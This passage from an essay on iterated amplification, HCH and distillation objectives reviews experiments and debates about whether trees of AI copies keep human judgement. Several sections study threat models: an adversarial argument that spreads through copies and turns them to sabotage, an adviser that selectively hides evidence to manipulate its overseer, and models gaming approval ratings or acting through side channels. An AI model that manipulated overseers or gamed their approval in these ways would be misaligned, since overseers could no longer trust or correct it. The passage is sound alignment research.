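The research organisation Ought studied how well people can do what it called factored cognition, which means solving a complex problem by breaking it into subproblems that others can solve without knowing what each subproblem is for. As of July, Ought (2018) had run only informal tests, with one person doing the whole breakdown in an app called Mosaic. It planned to try about five people next, to see how much harder the work became when they were truly isolated from each other. In December, Ought (2018) described a second app, Relay, for studying the strategies people invent when they don't have to use a tree of questions.

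In the Relay experiment, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and each would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans report in *solving math problems by relay* that between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem might have been enough for one person working alone to solve many of them.

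The failures show that players' understanding was lost between turns. On one problem, a faulty line of code was still there after a chain of 41 players, because finding it would have meant understanding both the problem and the program in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same person made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained request, such as one for a fast test of whether a number is prime.

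Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude that divided work fails. Most of the players were inexperienced and took few turns, only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone. Relay also arranged people in a line, while amplification uses a tree in which each assistant receives a question written for it.

Ought (2020) came closer to a tree in an experiment with the reviews of the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

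The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% (only two accepted) |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 69% | 91% |

Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row. Other settings for the full arguments gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on whether Ought used a typical judgement or one of the most sceptical ones. The method picked out some false claims, but the results don't establish that subclaims helped beyond what quotations alone achieved.

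Some errors arose because the evidence was hard to split into short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, including that one character had finished college, but no short quotation contained them all. Judges accepted nine false claims under one setting, and in eight of these cases they had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

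These experiments were small and their participants had little practice at working this way, so the results are weak evidence about what a tree of a million people could do if they all followed a well-tested method. For the same reason, the capability premise is hard to refute with human subjects, since amplification could work even if no experiment that researchers could afford ever showed that it did.

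### Language models that divide their own tasks

Language models make larger trees practical. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can "call" itself, which opens a fresh context for a subtask, and "return", which discards the working and passes only the answer back. The copies can make calls of their own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of frames, where the running copy can read only the top frame. A copy is therefore in much the same position as an assistant in the tree, who sees one question but not the larger problem it comes from.

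Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) report the most detailed results, in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system stores a long document outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model first receives only basic facts about the document, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that splits the document, calls language models on the pieces and combines their outputs. Because a program makes the calls, a few lines of code can launch thousands of them.

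Two of their tests require the model to use almost everything in the document. In OOLONG, it has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests with GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, and with the open model Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 delegated to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini.

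| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls to other copies | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Up to two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 76.0 out of 100 when it had a programming environment and weaker models to delegate to. This is a striking example of a group of limited models doing what one model can't. But more than half of the rise came from the programming environment alone, and the test has only 20 questions.

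Adding levels made Qwen3-Coder worse on both of these tests and on a third test about large collections of code, but better on a test that involved searching a thousand documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to mistakes in the programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote. When its helpers could also write programs and delegate, they made the same kinds of mistakes, and the failures spread. A group of models can therefore do worse than one model with the same tools, so even the requirement that helpers improve results "at all" is not guaranteed to be met.

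Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates finding a good way to divide a task from carrying out the division. It used LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with one level of calls. But in mathematics, adding calls lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers also gave it hints on how to break up the problems, the score with calls rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 65.6% overall. In iterated amplification, the person would supply this guidance, either directly or through a model that had learned from them.

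Models may be able to learn to divide tasks from fairly few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of the larger Qwen model working in this way on unrelated tasks. The smaller model's median improvement across four tests was 28%. This supports the 2018 finding that a model can learn to divide problems from far fewer examples than it needs to learn to solve them.

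None of these systems distils the group's answers into a new model, and their base models are not pure imitators, so the results are evidence only of what a tree can do. Most of the results also come from tasks with a definite answer and a fairly visible structure, such as working through a list of entries, which is easier to divide into pieces than developing a new theory.

### Mistakes in a million calls

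A tree six levels deep, in which each imitator has ten assistants, takes 1,111,111 calls. If every call has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the tree makes about 1,111 mistakes, of which about 1,000 are among the one million calls at the bottom level. Many may do little harm. In the transit example, one bad estimate of traffic at a minor stop would probably have little effect on the total, but in a proof, a single false step could ruin the result.

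Voting can remove most mistakes if they are independent. Suppose the system asks each question three times and keeps the majority answer. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the three are. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability of this is

$$P_3 = 3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about three in a million. The same calculation for five votes gives about one in a hundred million.

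| Votes per question | Total calls | Expected mistakes after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111,111 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 3,333,333 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5,555,555 | 0.01 |

These totals hold only if the voters on a question share the same subanswers, but copies of an imitator might each ask different subquestions. If every voter consulted ten assistants separately, and three voters answered each of those questions, the tree would need more than two billion calls.

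*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) ran a process of almost the same size on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier work, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but failed almost completely with more.

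Their system gave every move to a separate call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow, and returned one move and the new position. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree, the chance of completing $s$ moves with a lead of $k$ votes is

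$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.999$, a one-vote lead gives almost no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. A two-vote lead raises the chance to about 35%, and a three-vote lead raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

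This is strong evidence that unreliable calls can form a reliable process. It shows little about whether such a process can discover a strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They describe the experiment as a test of execution, not insight. The work was also a sequence of tiny steps, in which no call divided a question or weighed different answers.

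In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model work out how to split the problem. In some calls it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, in others it voted on the proposals, and in others it solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95%. This is closer to amplification, though multiplication has well-known rules for splitting. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or whether finding the split would sometimes take too much computation.

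The main weakness of the voting calculation is that it assumes errors are independent. Copies of one model share their training, so a question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others. If 1% of the mistakes in the million-call tree came from questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, there would be about 11 such questions, or one in 100,000. Five votes per question would then leave about 11 mistakes instead of 0.01, and a hundred votes would leave just as many.

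Copies of a model shared some mistakes even on the simple moves of the Hanoi puzzle. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never made a mistake on the same move. But in the full run, one move needed 18 votes because copies repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and tried to put a larger disk on a smaller one. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared mistakes by throwing out very long or badly formatted answers, which were often a sign of confusion. They suggest rewording questions or using different models to reduce shared mistakes further. A mix of models would also help a tree of imitators, but its answers would then depend on several different imitations of the same person.

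Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers agree. The Hanoi system required exact matches, which works for a move such as "disk 2 from the third peg to the second". Two good answers about the risks of a transit design might share few words, so another model would have to check whether they meant the same thing. In matters of judgement, a minority view also isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they saw, even false ones, so a simple majority would have approved more false arguments than a rule that gave more weight to the sceptics.

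### Imitators that may pass human level without the loop

The loop is built on the assumption that a plain imitator stays near human level until amplification lifts it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Developers train language models on writing by an enormous number of people, so one model can plan with broader knowledge than any single author had. With software tools, it can also search through possibilities much faster than people can, as AlphaGo did. Millions of copies could work together and exchange information much faster than human speech and writing allow. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system might exceed human ability just by making copies of itself.

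They present this as a danger because it means imitation doesn't reliably cap what an AI can do. They argue from the known advantages of computers and don't include an experiment that measures how much each advantage would improve a pure imitator's abilities. The results with recursive language models make part of the argument more credible, since the same models did much better once they could use a programming environment and call copies of themselves.

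The argument partly supports amplification. A large group of cooperating imitators is close to the tree that the loop is meant to build, so any advantage of such groups supports the capability premise. With broad knowledge, the imitators would also avoid much of the rediscovery that worried Yudkowsky. But if imitators can already go well beyond human ability by using tools and working in large groups, developers have less reason to go through many rounds of distillation.

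Some of the added ability also comes from programs rather than human judgement. A transit planner's imitator could have a program search ten million timetables for the one with the highest score. The result might be better than anything a team of planners would have drawn up, but how good it is for passengers would depend on how the program scored timetables.

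## Whether the tree keeps the judgement of the people in it

If every copy in the tree behaves exactly as the person would, the tree is anchored by definition, but possibly none of the people in it would endorse its answer. In the transit example, one planner estimates maintenance costs and another counts passengers, and perhaps neither would choose the design that their figures support.

### Good members and a bad whole

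Yudkowsky's 2018 critique, the source of the argument about people who live for one day, began with the point that well-behaved parts can form a badly behaved system. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky held that the room can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. He argued that the person's goodness likewise needn't carry over to the room, since the person can't influence even what the room orders from a restaurant.

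Christiano had told Yudkowsky that in a large group, before distillation, people would pass around each other's phone numbers and nobody would have a picture of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that a person's good intentions apply only to what that person understands. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help much, because a clerk in a group carrying out Hessian-free optimisation could refuse to write a symbol but couldn't tell whether the calculation served a good purpose or a bad one.

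Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't require them to. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes in the system that push towards results people don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. On this view, a lack of overview isn't dangerous in itself. For example, if no clerk in a payroll office knows the total budget, the clerks may make many mistakes, but the mistakes won't all serve some common goal.

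Whether the tree keeps people's judgement then depends on how the agents are combined. Christiano granted that well-meaning people can together carry out a harmful optimisation, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without this happening. If some problems can be solved only by a program that nobody in the tree understands, a tree that solves them will contain the kind of process he wants to exclude.

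In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano names two ways the tree could lose the judgement of the people in it. He calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the people it works for, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. People who are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group. One reason is that ideas and habits that spread well may become common in the group, and some of these could grow into something that pursues its own ends.

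The other reason is that a series of questions can be unreasonable as a procedure even if each question is reasonable. For example, someone might ask "What does the user want?", receive a description of the user's values, and then ask an assistant which behaviour is best according to that description. The group is now optimising for the description and ignoring any values it leaves out. If the description covers fares and journey times but omits passengers' dislike of changing trains, the group might recommend a network on which most journeys require four changes.

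Christiano doesn't think good sense is enough to avoid this. The person also has to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid introducing them. He expected this to go well mainly because he expected the theory to improve. The person the developers imitate would therefore need to be decent and competent, and either be an expert or follow instructions from experts.

Teams of current language models already have some of these problems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams worked either as a consultancy proposing solutions to businesses or as a software team building products. They met the business goals better than single agents did, but followed their ethical rules less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem dropped constraints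 that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

The result doesn't show that HCH would fail in the same way, because these models weren't imitating one careful person. Some of the failures also look easier to fix than the one Yudkowsky describes. A designer can attach the ethical constraints to every subquestion, but that won't help an assistant who can't tell whether the work violates them.

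The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) attributes failures of safety and fairness to how agents are connected. Its agents were all instructed to follow the same norms, but changing the order of their turns changed the outcome dramatically, because each agent read what earlier ones had written. If people behave similarly, there may be no single answer to what a group of them would decide until someone fixes who asks whom and in what order. An anchored model would then preserve the decision reached under the one arrangement its designers chose.

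### Safe at what level of ability?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who favours imitative amplification, is more confident. He writes that HCH "is just a bunch of humans after all". If developers can instruct those humans not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs by hand, he sees a strong case that the group is aligned, meaning that it is at least trying to do what people want, even if it makes honest mistakes. He also thinks it helps that developers know what they are aiming for, since they can reason about a tree of people by thinking about its members and how they interact.

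One reader answered that human society is also a group of humans, yet it often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what HCH would lose if the people in the tree followed the instructions, since people who see only small pieces of a problem may have no way to do complex work except by running programs they don't understand. Hubinger replied that this would make HCH uncompetitive, meaning less capable than rival systems, but not misaligned.

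Dai answered that alignment then becomes trivial. Developers could instruct everyone in the tree to answer simple arithmetic questions and nothing else. The tree would be safe but useless for choosing a transit system. It therefore means little to call HCH aligned without also saying how competent it is.

Hubinger accepted this and restated his claim. He thinks that if developers give actual people careful instructions, the resulting tree is more likely to be too weak than misaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a specific person rather than HCH at a specific level of ability, because nobody knows what strange things a tree might have to do to reach a given level.

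The restated claim is plausible, but a developer whose tree is too weak still has a problem, because the obvious remedy is to relax the instructions, which were part of the reason for trusting the tree. William Saunders, who later worked on the 2018 algorithm's code, thought that writing restrictions that still allow a highly capable system could itself take a lot of alignment research. He expected a tree to be safer on problems that people can divide up without any search for the answer that wins the most approval, but he worried that many problems can't be solved that way.

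Saunders also separated three ideas of what the "human" in HCH might be:

| The "human" | What determines the answers | Reason to trust the tree |
|---|---|---|
| A hired worker | The worker's own good sense | The worker means well and reasons in familiar ways, and others can read the messages |
| A hired worker with a manual | Rules for dividing questions, written and tested by safety researchers | The researchers know how workers apply the manual |
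| A lookup table | 100 million questions, each with subquestions and code for combining the answers | The researchers designed every entry, and can test the system or prove things about it |

Saunders found the case for the unaided worker incomplete, because a tree of sensible workers could hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident. Dai replied that relying on the manual and the table removes much of the original reason for optimism. A system that reasons as people do might cope with problems nobody had foreseen, but the author of a manual has to foresee them. Saunders conceded part of this, but noted that a worker with a manual can still understand a question with a typing error, and that researchers could add a thousand sanity checks to the table.

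### How one corrupted copy affects the rest

Even a well-designed tree may contain someone who stops cooperating. Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a tree of 1,111,111 people who each work for a day, the chance that at least one of them has such a day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}111{,}111} \approx 0.67$$

Voting can deal with independent failures of this kind, but it doesn't work against an attack, Christiano's term for a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade every other copy that sees it, so the copies can't outvote the failure.

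An attack could spread through the transit tree like this:

1. An assistant at the bottom level looks up what a similar railway cost. One document includes a clever argument that planners have a duty to understate costs and to persuade their colleagues to do the same.
2. The argument convinces the assistant, who returns a low figure and gives the argument as an explanation.
3. The person who asked the question reads the reply. This person is a copy of the assistant, so the argument is likely to work again. The person now sends it upwards with the next answer and includes it in new questions to other assistants.
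4. If the same thing happens at every level, the argument reaches the top in six steps. It also spreads downwards. Someone three levels below the top has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 people underneath, and can reach all of them through new questions.

A tree of copies lacks the variety of an ordinary organisation, where an argument that fools one manager may not fool the next. A random failure can also turn into an attack, because a copy who wants to cause harm knows which arguments would work on the others. Voting helps against this only if a program compares the answers and throws out the odd one before anybody reads it.

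A larger tree is more likely to include someone who is successfully attacked. Saunders therefore thought that letting people exchange long messages freely was neither scalable nor secure, and understood Christiano to expect that a tree that allowed this would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds.

### Small messages and what they cost

Saunders called the free arrangement high-bandwidth oversight. Each person has between 15 minutes and a day, receives requests in ordinary language, and can read as much of the material as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, everything a person reads, including the questions they receive and the answers they get back, must come from a limited set of possible messages. They can pass on longer material without looking at it.

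Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of $10^8$ possible messages and unsafe with $10^{30}$, but wasn't sure where between them the danger would begin. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^8$ messages cover every two-word combination, and $10^{30}$ allows about seven words. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so Saunders put the same range at about 10 to 38 words of typical text.

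The lower figure is based on how many questions people could test. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. Christiano guessed that testers deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. Ten people could then find as many attacks in a year as around 100 million random questions would. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack that worked on a careful person, and if it did, he thought the person could probably learn to resist it.

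To protect a tree that handles longer questions, Christiano hoped to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He measured simplicity by imagining that someone asks him to pick a question at random. If he would pick $Q$ with probability $\mu(Q)$, the complexity of $Q$ is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Half the time, he would pick by first thinking of some other question and then choosing one of the $N$ subquestions it would raise. The probability of picking a subquestion $Q'$ is therefore at least

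$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

where the $Q_i$ are all the questions that would raise $Q'$. For example, the question of when an event happened could arise from asking whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question raises 16 subquestions, the fraction is 1/32. A subquestion is then certain to be simpler than its parent if all the questions that could have raised it are together more than 32 times as likely as the parent alone. Put differently, it must leave out about five bits of information about the parent.

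If the pieces keep getting simpler until all of them are less complex than the simplest attack, nobody in the tree ever reads an attack. Repeating the process with groups of groups should make successful attacks more complex each time. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one.

Christiano tried the idea on an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In the tree, one copy could read "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire". A fourth could work out the meaning by asking them questions, without seeing the phrase itself. Persuasive arguments are harder to deal with, because at some point somebody has to judge whether they are sound. Christiano suggested judging them indirectly, by asking whether a conclusion follows from its premises without reading all of them in full. An argument might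 still look convincing at every level of indirectness, and then no number of rounds would filter it out. He couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as misleading. In a later note, he wrote that this way of breaking up questions can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

Small messages also remove abilities that people have. A translator uses the whole sentence to decide what each word means, but may be unable to explain how. If nobody in the tree can see the whole sentence, the translation will get worse. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the system may not know French at all and may only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts, and become arbitrarily capable that way.

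The tree might keep some human abilities but carry them out very differently. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argued about what a picture showed, and a judge could look at only one pixel. A player might say that the picture shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend this by describing the lines that form one ear, and so on down to a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested to him that a tree could classify images. A tree that did this would work very differently from a person recognising a cat.

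Saunders argued that this changes what the system imitates. If a person can receive only 100 million different messages, developers could record the response to each one and use the list in place of the person. The tree could then do only what a very large number of lookups in that list could do. He concluded that under low-bandwidth oversight, humans first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, and the AI learns those methods instead of learning to reason from humans. He also warned against defending the scheme by combining the intuitive appeal of the high-bandwidth version with Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth one.

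Limiting the length of messages makes it harder to keep human judgement in the tree. People who read long messages can apply their common sense to a whole problem, but one bad argument can spread to everyone. Shortening the messages limits how far an attack can spread, but it leaves most of the important judgements to whoever wrote the procedures. A tree of a million people following rules for single words would still depend on those people, but it would use little of what they know or care about.

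### Taking advice from a slightly smarter adviser

In 2025, the AI alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski proposed a different way to strengthen the person. Wyeth, who wrote up the plan, considered HCH and other forms of iterated amplification highly unstable. The plan replaces the crowd of copies, whom a person can consult freely, with a single adviser, an AI slightly smarter than the person. The adviser doesn't have to be trustworthy. A protocol, or fixed set of rules, determines which advice the person may ask for and when it is safe to act on it. Developers then train a successor to imitate the decisions of the person working with the adviser, and give the successor a smarter adviser of its own.

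The added intelligence comes from whatever method is used to train the adviser, whereas in iterated amplification it comes from teamwork. The person's judgement is supposed to survive because they still make the decisions and can ignore any advice that is too hard to check. Wyeth compares this to getting advice from someone equally clever who thinks 1.5 times as fast. Checking an idea is often easier than thinking of it, so a careful person could benefit from such an adviser without falling for bad advice.

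He illustrates the difference between safe and unsafe advice with a gamble. A person can take 6 dollars for certain or play a game that pays 10 dollars or nothing. The game picks one of ten published numbers at random. Each number is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. The game pays if the third digit of that number's input is a 1. If the digits are binary, each number has an even chance of winning, so the game is worth 5 dollars on average and the person should take the 6.

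Now an adviser who can reverse the function offers to help. It supplies the original inputs for some of the numbers, and the person checks them by running the function forwards. If the adviser shows that seven of the numbers win, the person should play. Even if the other three all lose, the game is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 = 7 \text{ dollars}$$

If the adviser shows only five winning numbers, the person should be more careful, because the adviser may have looked at all ten and hidden five losers. In that case the game is worth 5 dollars, less than the certain 6. Everything the adviser revealed was true, but acting on it would have cost the person money.

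The second version of the game changes only what the adviser could have known. Five of the numbers come from a function that the adviser can reverse, and the other five from a function that is too hard for it. The adviser shows that the first five all win. It can't have selected the others for being losers, so each still has an even chance:

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 7.5 \text{ dollars}$$

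The same five proofs now justify playing. Under this rule, which Wyeth and Demski call cryptographic pessimism, the person assumes the worst about anything the adviser could have worked out and hidden, but uses ordinary probabilities for anything the adviser could not have worked out.

The example also shows why the adviser must be only slightly smarter. If it could secretly reverse the harder function as well, it could offer its five proofs only when the other five numbers all lose. The person would then value the game at 7.5 dollars when it was worth only 5.

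Wyeth would begin with much tighter limits on communication than low-bandwidth oversight has. The adviser may only prove or disprove statements that the person has chosen, and a program checks the proofs. The adviser's only choice is whether to provide a proof, so it can send one bit per request. Over 100 requests, that still allows $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) different patterns of success and failure. But the adviser can't write persuasive text, and Wyeth thought it would have to be much smarter than the person to do harm with 100 bits, if it could do harm at all.

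Later advisers could have more freedom if earlier ones helped establish that this was safe, for example by looking for security holes in the software. But Wyeth warned that an early adviser might recommend a convincing but insecure protocol that lets a later one manipulate the person. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if developers did everything right, though he thought the failure might well come near human level, where people could perhaps still recover.

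Readers questioned whether anyone could guarantee that advice won't harm a person, given how complicated human values are. Wyeth replied that the proof would only have to show that following the protocol does no harm, at least on average, by a person's own standards, whatever their values are, so it wouldn't have to describe those values. He acknowledged that most of the mathematics, including the protocols themselves, remained to be worked out. The researcher Steven Byrnes separately objected that imitation can't capture how people learn over months.

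Wyeth later added a note saying he doubted the plan was workable. Developers can limit how much computing an adviser does while it answers, but a language model has already done an enormous amount during training. It may have learned methods, or even answers, that would take far too long to work out from scratch. In the gamble, a person might rule out reversing the harder function because it would take a thousand years, without knowing that the adviser had learned a shortcut in training.

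His essay *paradigms for computation* gives the background to this doubt. He writes that language models learn offline in order to learn online, meaning that long training beforehand lets them learn quickly from the text in front of them. He knew of no well-developed theory of this process. A trained network resembles a large circuit, and he thought theorists had almost no way to prove what such a circuit cannot do. For questions of a fixed size, a big enough circuit can solve any problem by storing the answers.

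In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth dropped the adviser and proposed imitating a single person directly, partly because he found it very hard to see how anyone could verify that an adviser was no smarter than expected. He still thought the adviser protocol could help theorists make progress on a simpler form of the alignment problem.

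## Copying the amplified answer or maximising approval of it

To turn a tree of imitators into one fast model, developers can train the model to copy the answers the amplified overseer would give, or to produce answers the overseer would rate highly. The second objective could weaken the model's anchoring to human judgement, because the highest-rated answer may be one that the people being imitated would never have written.

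### The two formulas

Let $M$ be the current model and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ the amplified overseer, a person working with copies of $M$. The new model, $M'$, gives an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ with probability $M'(A \mid Q)$. Imitative amplification looks for the $M'$ that maximises

$$J_{\text{copy}}(M') = \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)(Q)}\left[\log M'(A \mid Q)\right]$$

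This is behavioural cloning with the amplified overseer as the demonstrator. Approval-based amplification maximises

$$J_{\text{approve}}(M') = \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{A \sim M'(\cdot \mid Q)}\left[R(Q, A)\right]$$

where $R(Q, A)$ is the rating that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ gives the answer. Under the copying formula, the overseer writes the answers and $M'$ learns to predict them. Under the approval formula, $M'$ writes the answers and the overseer only rates them. In Christiano's usual version, the model offers two answers, and the person picks the better one after asking the model some subquestions. The answers to those subquestions go through the same kind of training.

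Suppose the question is which transit design a city should build, and the amplified overseer might write one of three reports:

| Report | How often the overseer would write it | The overseer's rating, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: a range of costs and the main risks | 80% | 0.7 |
| Brief: a recommendation with no figures | 19.9% | 0.6 |
| Confident: a single low cost and no risks | 0.1% | 0.9 |

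A perfect copy writes the three reports in the same proportions as the overseer, with an average rating of 0.68. A model that maximises approval always writes the confident report and scores 0.9. If the confident report is misleading, approval training has made the model always repeat a mistake that the overseer rarely makes. But if the third report had instead earned the same rating by pointing out a cheaper route that nobody had considered, always writing it would be a large improvement. The formula depends only on the rating, so the result is only as good as the overseer's ability to tell these two cases apart.

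It isn't obvious how approval training makes the next overseer more capable. William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), raised this puzzle in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. In his example of an Atari game, a model that has learned to choose good moves is not necessarily better at judging them. He suggested that judging a move raises further questions, such as which fact about its consequences would be most useful to know. A model can also learn to answer these questions through approval training, which gives the overseer better information for judging moves.

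### The best possible model under each objective

Hubinger compares the objectives by asking what a model that performed optimally on each would be like. He calls an objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned, by which he means at least trying to do what people want.

The optimum of copying is HCH, at least with unlimited training data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. The optimum of approval is harder to describe. It isn't simply the answer that HCH would rate most highly, because the overseer in each round relies on models that earlier rounds trained for approval. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* expands the training procedure into a tree in which people alternate with models:

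```
copying:    a person, who consults
            `-- people, who consult
                `-- people ...

approval:   the newest model, trained for a high rating from
            `-- a person, who consults
                `-- an older model, trained for a high rating from
                    `-- a person, who consults
                        `-- an even older model ...
```

Predicting the approval tree requires reasoning about people and how they interact, and also knowing what a model will do to get a high rating from the particular person and assistants below it. This may differ at every level. Hubinger thinks it extremely likely that models can game human approval, since people already do this to each other all the time.

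Hubinger judges an objective by its optimum, even though no real training run reaches it, because machine learning keeps getting better at optimising whatever objective it is given. A rating that is a good guide to the quality of today's models' answers can be a bad guide to the answers a much stronger optimiser would find. If the optimum itself is acceptable, stronger optimisation is less likely to break the connection between score and quality. He doesn't treat this as a guarantee, because a model could still go wrong before reaching the optimum.

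A reader objected that no objective passes the test if it scores only a model's answers, because for any perfect model there is another that breaks into the computer's operating system and then gives the same answers. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. This fixes the definition, but the copying formula above scores only the text of the answer. So the claim that copying is outer aligned at optimum assumes that developers have closed off the other channels or included them in the score.

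In principle, an approval objective can have HCH as its optimum if the overseer writes an answer before seeing the model's and then rates only how close the two are. Hubinger is sceptical because raters would still see the model's answer, and a persuasive one could change how they judge closeness. He sees more promise in training an approximation of HCH by copying and then using it to judge another model, though the judged model would no longer be HCH. Saunders thought approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned, but said he still needed to give a fuller argument for why it wouldn't fail.

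### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

Christiano has usually described reward training as the intended method of distillation, though the comparison to AlphaGo Zero is an exception. In the long run, he expected to combine reward training with imitation. He argued that copying an expert exactly is generally much harder than doing the expert's task, particularly when there are many possible outputs. A language model writes one word at a time, so to copy the planner's timetable it has to start by predicting the first departure time, which the planner may have chosen only after working out all the later connections. Any good timetable would satisfy the city, but the copying formula rewards only the planner's. Once the amplified overseer becomes too capable for the new model to copy exactly, developers also need some measure of which errors matter.

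Wei Dai made the case for approval with a question about cryptography. Suppose the task is to design a secure cipher, and one subtask is to try to break a candidate. An overseer who has to demonstrate the work must know how to divide up codebreaking. That seems to require an expert, and even an expert might be limited to known methods. An overseer who rates answers only has to recognise a successful attack, which looks much easier.

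Christiano didn't accept that copying has this limit. The overseer could divide the problem like this:

1. Ask one copy of the model to break the cipher.
2. Ask another copy to break it.
3. Generate a random attempt.
4. Evaluate all three and return the best.

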